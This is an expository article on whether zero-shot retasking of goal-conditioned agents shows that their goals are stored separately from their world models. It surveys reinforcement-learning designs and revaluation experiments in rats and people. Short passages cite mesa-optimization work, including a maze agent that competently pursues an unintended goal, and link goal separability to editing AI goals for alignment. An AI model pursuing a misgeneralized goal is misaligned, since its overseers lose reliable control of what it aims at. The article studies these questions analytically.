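# Zero-Shot Retasking of Goal-Conditioned Agents as Evidence for Separable Goals

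## Goal-conditioned agents and what a separable goal would be

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that takes a goal as one of its inputs and chooses actions to reach it. The goal may be a position for a robot arm, a formula in logic, or a sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf". Some of these agents can pursue goals that never came up in training, without further training. This ability is called zero-shot retasking. It may suggest that the agent stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world, much as a car's navigation system can change its destination without changing its map. A goal stored this way is a separable goal. Whether retasking is evidence for separable goals depends on what else could produce the same behavior. Answering that requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

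### States, actions, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning models the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which maps states to actions. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

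A value function gives the total reward to expect. V(s) is the total from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over possible next states (the E). Someone who knows the transitions and rewards can solve this equation without acting in the world, by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define planning as using a model of the environment in this way to compute value functions and thereby improve a policy. An agent can also estimate Q by trial and error, and then act without a model by taking the action with the highest Q.

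In this basic setup the reward function is fixed, so the agent has only one goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with many goals, where each goal g has a test that any state either passes or fails. The test may require one exact state or only some property, such as a given x coordinate. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step on which the state fails the test. The policy becomes π(s, g), which maps the current state and goal to an action, and the value function becomes Q(s, a, g). If the agent cannot see the whole state, its history of observations and actions replaces s. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the policy this way and treats the environment and the task as two variables, each of which can change between episodes.

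Andrychowicz and colleagues write that the goal "influences the agent's actions but not the environment dynamics". For example, doors stay where they are whichever room the agent is heading for. But a policy need not keep the goal separate from the dynamics. The notation π(s, g) specifies only that the policy takes a state and a goal as inputs. One policy may compute its action by a long search and another may look it up in a table, and both are written π(s, g).

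### Four rooms and three agents

Sutton and colleagues used a small grid world of four rooms joined by hallways, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right and one move in three goes in the wrong direction. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) simplified it in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* by removing this randomness. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, and a fifth action, "stay", ends the episode at a goal. The reward is −0.1 per step and 2 at the goal. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) still uses the layout, starting from four rooms with a goal in each and scaling up to sixteen.

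Suppose each room is five cells by five, with a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between neighboring rooms, for a total of 104 cells. The rooms are northwest, northeast, southwest and southeast, and each has one possible goal at its center. From the center of the northwest room, the northeast goal is six moves away and worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, while the southeast goal is twelve moves away and worth 0.8. A step in the wrong direction lowers the total reward by 0.2, because the agent has to walk back.

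Now take three agents, each of which receives a position and a goal and returns a move.

The planner stores a map of where each move leads from every cell, and a single register that contains the goal. Before moving, it assigns 2 to the goal cell, 1.9 to every cell one move away, 1.8 to every cell two moves away, and so on until the whole grid has numbers. It then always steps to a cell with a higher number. If the register contains a different goal cell, the planner recalculates the numbers using the same map.

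The lookup table has 104 × 4 = 416 entries, one move for each cell and goal. Its builder filled it by running the planner from every cell and recording the moves. The table contains no map and does no arithmetic.

The third agent is a neural network that takes in numbers for the position and the goal. Training adjusted its weights until its move matched the planner's in all 416 cases, but nobody has looked at how it chooses its moves.

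On the four trained goals, no observer could tell the three agents apart. A new goal, such as a corner cell of the northeast room, distinguishes two of them, because the planner goes there and the table has no entry for it. Zero-shot retasking therefore rules out a table that covers only the trained goals. But it is easy to build a larger table, with 104 × 104 = 10,816 entries, that holds a first move for every pair of starting cell and goal cell. That table can meet any request for a cell, including requests no user has made before.

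The big table's goals are new only to the user, since its builder had to put the routes in. But a network can reach goals that are new to the network itself without anything like a map. Imagine one that learned to reach three of the four goals, always starting from the center of a room. It could have learned a simple rule of matching the goal's column, then its row. Because the doorways line up with the room centers, this rule also reaches the fourth goal by a shortest path on the first attempt. But if the same network starts in the far top corner of the northwest room and is given the northeast goal, it walks along the top row into the wall and stays there. The rule is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but can fail in a new case. Such a network might also keep no record of the goal after its first few steps of computation, only the gap between the goal and its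 own position. Editing that gap would amount to moving the agent as much as moving the goal.

### Three claims that retasking might support

"An agent can be retasked" may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the agent reaches goals it was not trained on. Watching the agent is enough to check this, at least for the goals and starting points tested.

The claim of recoverable dynamics is that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the world works. This is true of the big table. For the route from the top right cell of the northwest room to the cell straight across the wall, the stored first move is "down", toward the doorway, not "right". Anyone who knows where the cells lie can infer a wall from that entry, and can find every stretch of wall between the rooms from the other entries. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025)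 proved a general result of this kind for agents that are competent enough across many multi-step goals. They note that the result establishes a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

The last claim is that the goal is separable, meaning that the agent holds it in a distinct internal state, and changing that state alone redirects the agent's behavior without changing its knowledge of the world. The planner has a separable goal by construction. The big table doesn't, even though it succeeds on every goal and has recoverable dynamics.

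The table takes the goal as an input, and a different input gives different behavior, but this does not make its goal separable. Every goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input by definition, because g is an argument of π. In the table, g picks out one of 104 columns, and each column is a complete policy with its own copy of every wall. The columns share no knowledge of the world that could stay intact while the goal changes. If the doorway between the northwest and northeast rooms is bricked up, the planner needs one correction to its map, after which its routes to all goals are right (the northeast goal is now eighteen moves from the northwest center, the long way round). In the table, every route between those two rooms now ends at a wall. There are 1,250 such routes (25 × 25 in each direction), spread over fifty goals, and each goal's column needs its own corrections.

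The network's success on new goals does not show whether the network resembles the planner, the table, the column-then-row rule, or some mixture with a map for two of the rooms and memorized moves for the rest.

Failure to pursue a new goal also doesn't show that an agent lacks a separable goal. If the planner's map lacks both doorways of the southeast room, it will find no route into that room from any other, even though its goal is still stored in a register that anyone can rewrite. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that consistent failure may reflect a limit on what the agent can do rather than the absence of a goal.

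An older distinction lies behind all this. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective, and if it represents that objective explicitly. Whether a system does so is "a property of its internal structure", so its inputs and outputs don't settle the matter. Their example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; the human who designed it did the searching. They therefore distinguish the behavioral objective, which is whatever a perfect observer would infer from a system's actions, from the mesa-objective, which is the objective that a learned optimizer actually uses when it chooses. The planner and the table have the same behavioral objective on the four goals, and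 only the planner optimizes anything. (Its objective came from a programmer. If training had produced a planner inside the network, the contents of that planner's register would be a mesa-objective.)

A separable goal is not quite the same as an internal objective. A learned optimizer could store its objective in the same weights as its map of the environment, so that changing one would damage the other. A network could also keep its goal in a replaceable state but act on it through learned responses, without any search.

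Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that questions like these have objective answers. Their running example is a mouse heading for some cheese, whose goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to hunger. They argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because a researcher who trains a detector for internal goals still has to decide where one goal stops and a more finely specified one starts. They also say such research assumes that goals correspond to distinct internal states. The four rooms have the same ambiguity, since "the center cell", "the northeast room" and "the next room to the east" can all describe the same walk. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to give the goal its one correct name, but less serious for separability, which is a claim about what happens when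 somebody changes a particular state. An experimenter can check whether the agent then heads somewhere else with its competence intact before agreeing on what to call the goal. The answer will still depend on which goals and worlds the experimenter tries.

### Why it matters which claim is true

One reason to care is prediction. An agent's behavior in familiar conditions does not determine its behavior in new ones, even if it has a good model of its world and a known goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximize an outcome score that also depends on blood pressure. Two different internal models agree exactly on everything observed so far for both treatments. Patients then start taking a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level.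 Under one model, treatment 1 now has an expected score of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2. Under the other, treatment 0 has 0.8 and treatment 1 has 0.4. No amount of earlier observation can determine which treatment the system will choose. The paper derives conditions under which an observer can rule out some choices, but neither treatment can be ruled out here.

In that example, the observer knows that the system has a world model and what its goal is. With the third agent in the four rooms, the observer knows neither. After seeing the same 416 correct moves, an observer who thinks the agent is a planner will predict that it turns south when the east doorway closes, while one who thinks it is a lookup table will predict that it walks into the bricks.

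Real agents show smaller versions of the gap. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grid mazes one move at a time toward a marked square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, as one would hope from an agent that steers by the goal. Then they added a key to the maze, with no door for it to open. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key about two times in three. The success rate alone would not have revealed this. They also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a coarse map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. This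 is better evidence about structure than success is, but being able to read information from the model's activity does not show that someone could change that information separately.

The other reason is control. We can redirect the planner by writing a new cell into its register, but redirecting the table to a place it has no column for requires writing a new column. If we don't know how a network works, we usually have to train it further. That adjusts weights that may serve both route-finding and the goal, so the network may lose some of its skills or keep parts of the old goal. Plans to align AI systems by editing their goals therefore depend on those goals being separable.

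A separable goal also carries a risk, because an agent that stays competent under any goal stays competent under a wrong one, which it can acquire during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" always earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate flawlessly to a red object, still skilled at mazes but pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

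## Training one agent to pursue many goals

Like the four-rooms lookup table, which has a separate column for every goal, the Horde architecture of 2011 gave an agent a separate value function for each goal. These functions all learned from one stream of experience, but each new goal still required training a new one. Later designs use either a single network that takes the goal as an input or a planner that receives the goal as a cost to minimize. They differ in how fully they separate the goal from the rest of what the agent has learned.

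### One value function for every goal

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained one neural network, V(s, g), to estimate the expected reward from state s when the goal is g. They reasoned that goals have as much structure as states do. In a grid world, most positions have almost the same value for two neighboring goal cells, so most of what the network learns about one goal also applies to the other.

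The simplest such network takes the state and the goal as one long input. Schaul and colleagues mostly used a two-stream form instead. One network, φ, turns the state into a short list of numbers (an embedding), and another, ψ, turns the goal into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the value:

V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

To train the two streams, they built a table with a row for each state and a column for each training goal, and filled it with known values. They then used matrix factorization, a standard technique, to find a short list of numbers for each row and each column such that the products of these lists reproduce the table as closely as possible. They trained φ to produce the row lists from descriptions of the states, and ψ to produce the column lists from descriptions of the goals. ψ can then compute a list for a new goal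 without a new column in the table. On a small two-room grid, this method learned about ten times faster than training both streams at once.

Factorization works because such tables are very repetitive. In one illustration, Schaul and colleagues compressed the four rooms to three numbers per cell. One number seemed to separate the inside of a room from its corners, and the other two to encode which room the cell was in. With three numbers for each cell as a position and three as a goal, the 104-cell grid of the previous section would take 624 numbers instead of 10,816.

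The network can also learn without a table of known values, by bootstrapping, which means using its own estimate for the next state as part of the training target. After action a leads from s to s′, the update for a goal g is

Q(s, a, g) ← α [ r_g + γ_g · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g) ] + (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g)

Here r_g is the reward under goal g, γ_g is the discount, which drops to 0 at the goal, and α sets how far the estimate moves. A single step can train the values for any goal, including goals the agent was not pursuing at the time. The update was unstable, but Schaul and colleagues made it more stable by computing the value from the distance between the two embeddings.

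They scored policies on a scale from 0 (random movement) to 1 (optimal behavior). After training on a random half of the cells in one room as goals, the network did usefully well on the other half. They then trained on goals in three of the four rooms and tested on goals in the last one, where the policy scored 0.24, give or take 0.08. Even this depended on some familiarity with the last room. The network had already learned values for positions there, and φ and ψ could share their first layers, so features learned for cells as positions could carry over to cells as goals. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where eating each pellet was a goal, they trained on 29 pellets. The network's predicted values for five other pellets resembled those of value functions trained directly on those five.

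Arora (2024) used the four rooms again in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, with 25 goals in three of them, and added an upper level that chooses among skills lasting several steps. This version reached three goals in the unseen room in fewer steps than the plain design.

### Learning from failed attempts

If the reward is −1 on every step until success, an agent that never succeeds learns little, because all its attempts score equally badly. Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a row of n bits, which the agent had to match to a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so an exploring agent practically never sees a success. Standard deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

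Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal the agent reached. If a robot arm was supposed to push a box to the left edge of a table but left it in the middle, the recording shows how to push a box to the middle. Relabeling is valid because the goal does not affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions. With relabeling, the same algorithm solved the task with 50 bits.

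They also trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. The arm learned to do all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and solved none without it. Relabeling worked best with positions that the object reached later in the same attempt and worst with goals drawn at random from all past experience.

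On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, because small errors in the camera's estimate of the box position made it fail. After it was retrained in simulation with about a centimeter of noise, it succeeded in all five. The targets varied between trials, so each exact target was almost certainly new. But they came from the same region as the training targets, so this test resembles the random half of a room and is much easier than the unseen fourth room.

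### Planning toward a goal that can be swapped

A planner on a learned world model uses the goal differently. Training covers only prediction: an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent, and a predictor takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent. To act, the planner samples many sequences of actions, runs each one through the predictor, and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

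cost = average over steps k of ‖ẑ_k − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_k is the predicted latent after k steps. The goal appears only in z_goal, which is usually the encoding of a picture of the desired outcome.

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, specified goals with sentences instead of pictures. They trained a small additional network that takes the current latent and an encoding of a sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" and outputs z_goal. They left the encoder, predictor and planner unchanged. The test scenes show a flat arena with a disc-shaped pusher, a few small objects and two colored zones. When the task was only to move the pusher to a zone, the planner succeeded in 84% of trials with sentences and 100% with pictures.

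They also checked whether the sentence was selecting the zone by swapping the two zones, so that one of the wrong color sat where targets usually lie. In 300 episodes the pusher never ended at the wrong zone, and it succeeded 252 times, against 253 before the swap. With the sentence blanked out, it succeeded in 1 of 400 trials. This is good evidence that the words determined the destination, at least for colors and zones that the additional network had trained on.

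Pushing objects went much worse. When a single sentence described the goal, success was 6% on the medium pushing scenes and 4% on the hard ones, compared with 30% and 17% with a picture. Splitting the push into three sentences, starting with getting behind the object, raised success to about 25% on both. Pictures of the same stages raised it to 62% and 55%, so this planner has difficulty with distant goals even when they are specified exactly. Strohm and colleagues attribute this partly to prediction errors that accumulate over a long plan.

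The researchers' first attempt with an off-the-shelf world model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The pusher's actions changed so little of the image from one step to the next that the encoder left both the pusher and the objects out of its latents, and the researchers could not recover either position from them. Doubling the radius of the objects did not help, because they still rarely moved. The goal could be replaced as easily in this planner as in the later one, but z_goal could not represent where an object should go. The researchers then added a training objective, recovering the action from two consecutive latents, which forced the encoder to keep track of what moves and raised success to 35%.

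### Joining pieces of separate trajectories

Hindsight relabeling takes its best goals from later in the same trajectory. If one recorded trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, no example relabeled this way pairs A with C. Reaching C from A requires combining the two trajectories, which researchers call stitching. The four-rooms planner does this automatically, because its map does not depend on which walk revealed which doorway. Stitching is therefore a reasonable test of whether a learner has pooled its knowledge across goals.

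*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged "ant" must walk through a maze to a given location. In the "navigate" recordings, the ant wanders through the whole maze. The "stitch" recordings each cover at most four maze cells, so the agent may have to join up to eight of them to reach the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for four methods. Behavior cloning copies recorded actions and treats a state reached later in the recording as the goal. Contrastive RL estimates the values of the recorded behavior. Quasimetric RL learns a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). HIQL chooses a subgoal and heads for it.

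| Maze | Recordings | Behavior cloning | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | HIQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | navigate | 29 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Medium | stitch | 45 | 53 | 59 | 94 |
| Large | navigate | 24 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Large | stitch | 3 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Giant | navigate | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Giant | stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The ant fails partly because walking is hard for it. When a simple moving point replaced the ant, quasimetric RL reached 50% on the giant maze's stitch recordings, while the five other methods tested stayed at 0. Subgoals still help the ant most. In a newer comparison in *MSPR* (2026), HIQL, which uses subgoals, led on all five stitch environments and averaged 87% when the agent received exact positions instead of images, against 61% for the best method without subgoals.

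The usual explanation for stitching is bootstrapping, which passes value estimates from one trajectory to another wherever they meet. But outside small grids, trajectories almost never meet exactly. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), using a grid where the agent carries boxes to targets. In one task, the agent trains only on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and is tested on a diagonal move. In another, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do during testing.

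Learners without bootstrapping, which estimate values from complete attempts, also stitched, especially on the task with missing boxes. Enlarging the value network mattered more than whether the learner used bootstrapping. On the diagonal task, though, performance fell quickly as boxes were added, even with bootstrapping. An agent might put one box in the goal quarter while others were still in the quarter between, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

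Another remedy changes only the training data. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, trained a generative model that takes a state and an action and samples states the agent might later occupy. They trained it by bootstrapping, so its samples can follow one recording and then continue along another. They added the samples as goals for behavior cloning, and average success on stitching tasks rose from 31% to 79% in mazes, from 29% to 56% with image inputs, and from 13% to 52% in object manipulation.

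The finished policy in that experiment is an ordinary π(s, g) that imitates actions. The generative model joined the pieces beforehand, much as the builder of the big lookup table ran a planner to fill it in. An agent that reaches C from A may therefore have been trained on the joined route, so its success does not show that it combines the pieces when it acts.

### Goals farther away than any in training

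A policy trained only on nearby goals may fail to reach distant ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when it will succeed. Their key condition is planning invariance, which means the policy takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way there, or π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w). Suppose such a policy is optimal for every pair of states less than a distance c apart. For a goal up to 2c away there is a waypoint within c, and the best action toward the waypoint is also the best action toward the goal. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and so on. Myers and colleagues proved that a policy minimizing a quasimetric distance is planning invariant.

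The proof assumes that the policy succeeds on nearby goals everywhere, but real networks lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measured η, the fraction of success that remains after a doubling. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a network with a built-in quasimetric and about 0.5 for networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings. If those rates held, a goal eight times as far away would keep about half of the original success with the quasimetric and an eighth with straight-line distance. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated ant on goals within 10 meters and tested it on farther ones, and no method generalized perfectly.

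In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), behavior-cloned policies got worse at reaching nearby goals as their relabeled training goals moved farther away. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined in the same way, but less. Performance could stay high when training mixed a few distant goals with many near ones.

### What each design guarantees

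In the two-stream value function, changing the goal changes ψ(g) and leaves φ(s) as it was, so the goal is separate from the agent's current position. It is not separate from the map. No entry in either list stands for the wall between the northwest and northeast rooms. For a goal just east of the wall, ψ has to produce a list that gives low values to the cells just west of it, so the weights of ψ must reflect where the walls are. If someone bricked up a doorway, both networks would generally need retraining. (Successor features, a related design, split the value function into predictions about future states and a set of weights for the goal.)

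Hindsight relabeling relies on goals being separate from dynamics in the world, but it does not build that separation into the network. The arm's policy took the state and the goal as one joined input and passed it through three small layers that could mix them freely. The goal part of the input was the target's offset from the box, so it changed when either the target or the box moved. To recover the target's actual location, the network would have had to add the gripper's position, the box's offset from the gripper and the target's offset from the box.

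The planner gives the strongest guarantee because its predictor never receives the goal and overwriting z_goal changes no weights, so the world model stays unchanged. Training has to produce latents that contain whatever the goal is about, and the distances between latents have to shrink as the agent makes progress. The language version weakens the guarantee a little, because the additional network computes z_goal from the current scene as well as the sentence. Strohm and colleagues recomputed z_goal halfway through each episode, and without this step, success across all scenes fell from 24.5% to 19.5%. Copying a z_goal computed this way into another scene would probably carry over some of the old scene too.

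## Experiments that change the goal and the world separately

The designers of the planner in the previous section built it to keep its goal separate from its world model. Researchers studying a rat, or a trained network whose workings nobody has traced, often have only behavior as evidence. Since 1930, psychologists have tested for this separation by letting an animal learn, then changing either which outcomes are worth getting or how its surroundings work, and watching whether its behavior adjusts before it has practiced under the new conditions. These are called revaluation tests.

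### Learning a maze without a reward

Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran rats through a maze once a day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, compares rats that found food in the goal box every day with rats that first found it there on day 11. On day 12 the newly fed rats did as well as the rats that had eaten there all along. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward and did not use it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

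In the simplest kind of reward learning, a meal strengthens only the moves just before it, so one meal is too little to teach a whole route by trial and error. The rats must therefore have learned something on the unfed days that did not depend on food. But because the experiment changed only the reward and not the maze, it can't show whether the rats had a map or had learned only which places usually followed which during their own wandering.

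### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation works in the opposite direction, by lowering the value of a reward. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Adams and Dickinson first did this in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

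Leaving the lever empty during the test meant that no rat pressed it and received a pellet that had become disgusting, so the rats could not have learned from the test to avoid it. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now bad. A rat that had learned only to press when the lever was there would have kept pressing.

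*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 study by Adams in which some rats kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. Rats cut back on devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they pressed as much for it as for food that was still good. The overtrained rats look more like the lookup table than the planner, though during training both groups pressed a lever and ate.

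The effect depends on the kind of training. Colwill and Rescorla reported in the 1980s that even after extensive training, rats stayed sensitive to the food's value if they had been choosing between actions that earned different foods. Klossek and colleagues tested this on 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons to play clips from two cartoons. Half could choose between the two icons, and half saw one icon at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until it was dull, and gave the children both icons with the clips switched off. The children who had trained with a choice preferred the icon for the fresher cartoon, while the others showed no sensitivity to the change. Practice at choosing seems to matter more than the number of different rewards. This is mildly encouraging for goal-conditioned agents,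 because their training makes the right action depend on the goal.

Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it. In earlier work that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats that had fallen ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing the lever for it until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Rescorla, using a somewhat different setup, found that pressing dropped without the second taste. A rat that fails the test may therefore still have a goal that can change, but the experimenter's change has not yet reached whatever controls its lever pressing.

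Studies of people have the same problem. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that after three days of training, people kept pressing a key for a snack even when they had eaten their fill of it, but three later studies failed to reproduce this. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some participants still wanted the food, perhaps to take home, so they used money instead and turned one outcome into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students adjusted. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who did not. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) changed the world rather than the reward, so that pressing a key made a payoff less likely rather than more. Overtrained people cut back as much as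 less-trained ones. Other laboratories have not always replicated the animal result either, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022).

### Predicting where a policy leads

An agent can pass some of these tests without a map. The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table M for one fixed policy. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. Let T contain the probability of each move under that policy, and let r contain the reward in each state. The values of the states are then

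V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

*Reward Bases* (2024) gives this derivation and its main consequence, that an agent with a stored M can immediately calculate correct values for a new r.

An agent can learn M by exploring without reward, which is enough to reproduce latent learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models it this way. Tolman and Honzik's initially unrewarded rats could therefore have matched the fed rats by using a table of expected visits instead of a map.

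Successor features, from Barreto and colleagues (2017), replace individual states with a short list of features. A vector w gives the reward for each feature, and

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ(s, a) is the total amount of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. (This ψ is unrelated to the goal network of the previous section, which shares the symbol.)

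The four rooms show what this buys. Take an agent whose policy, at the center of the northwest room, picks east or south at random and then walks straight on to the center of the next room, where the episode ends. Its three features are arriving at the northeast center, arriving at the southwest center, and the number of steps. Both walks take six steps, so

ψ(center, east) = (1, 0, 6)
ψ(center, south) = (0, 1, 6)

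With the same rewards as before and the northeast center as the goal, w = (2, 0, −0.1). East is worth 1.4 and south −0.6, so the agent goes east. If w changes to (0, 2, −0.1), the two values swap, and the agent goes south on its next attempt without any learning.

The next experiment restores the old w and bricks up the doorway between the northwest and northeast rooms. The stored ψ(center, east) is still (1, 0, 6), so east still scores 1.4 and the agent walks into the new wall. If the agent learns ψ step by step, hitting the wall corrects the entry for the cell beside the doorway, but the entry for the center, two moves back, stays wrong until the agent sets out from there again. Correcting the entry for east would still not get the agent to its goal. The detour starts south, but the entry for south has a 0 for the northeast center because the old policy always stopped in the southwest room.

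A new goal can cause trouble even when no wall moves. If we add a fourth feature for arriving at the southeast center, the entries for east and south both contain a 0 for it, because the old policy never went there. East and south therefore score the same whatever reward w assigns to the southeast center, even though every doorway on the way is open.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* describes ψ as the environment's dynamics and w as the task's preferences. This overstates the separation, because ψ reflects the dynamics under one policy. Even if w is replaced, ψ may still suit only the old goals.

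### Changed rewards and changed connections

A change like the bricked doorway may distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor representation, and Momennejad and colleagues tested people this way in 2017. Participants learned two chains of states, each running from its own starting state through a middle state to an end state, and one end state paid more. They then went through the chains again, starting from the middle states. In one condition the payments at the two end states had been swapped, and in another the payments were the same but each middle state now led to the other end state. Both changes reversed which starting state was better, and participants had to work this out without having gone through the changed chains from the start. They adjusted better to the swapped payments than to the swapped connections.

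Starting in the middle also makes the test fair, because even a planner would walk into the bricks if it had no chance to discover them. The participants saw every change for themselves and then had to connect it to a choice two steps earlier.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger online version with 520 people and ten states per environment. Participants had 24 trials from the start to learn the best of four paths. They then had nine trials beginning partway along, where something had changed, and finally five from the start without feedback. The table gives the predicted adjustments for three kinds of learner. The habit learner stores only the value of each action, as in ordinary Q-learning.

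| Change partway along | Habit learner | Successor representation | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger reward where there was already a small one | no | yes | yes |
| New reward at an empty state on the usual path | no | yes | yes |
| New reward at a state the usual path skips | no | no | yes |
| Different connections between states | no | no | yes |

Neither planning nor habit nor a standard mixture of the two could explain people's choices. Musial and colleagues think it likely that people used something like a successor representation for random wandering rather than for their own best route. That representation would cover places that the best route skips, but it would still be wrong if the connections changed.

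Two of their results make the pattern harder to interpret. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections might also produce it, in which case the gap would reflect how fast people learn rather than how they store knowledge. And in simulation, the successor representation showed its expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily. Otherwise, it failed to adjust to any kind of change. A failure to adjust to new rewards is therefore not good evidence that an agent stores precomputed values.

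Both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on habit when the task took place in a virtual bar than when it took place in a virtual apartment. So the same kind of learner can be more flexible about its goals in one setting than in another.

### Retasking to any reward function

Successor features work poorly when the new goal calls for a route that the old policy didn't take. Generalized policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced along with successor features, softens the problem by storing ψ for several policies. Given a new w, the agent works out the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

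π(s) = the action a with the largest value of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as the best stored policy, as long as the stored predictions are exact.

The agent can also go to different rooms from different cells, which no single stored policy does. Suppose it has four policies, one for walking to each room's center, and a new task gives a reward of 2 at the northeast center and 1.5 at the southwest center. At the northwest center, going to the northeast center is worth 1.4 and going to the southwest center 0.9, so the agent heads northeast. One cell north of the southwest center, the values are 0.9 and 1.4 respectively, so it steps south. But each policy has its own ψ, so if a doorway closes, the agent has to separately correct every ψ whose routes use it, as with the columns of the lookup table.

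Forward-backward representations drop the fixed list of policies and the hand-picked features. A vector z labels a whole family of policies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a network F and a network B together approximate how often policy π_z will visit a state s⁺ after action a in state s:

visits(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

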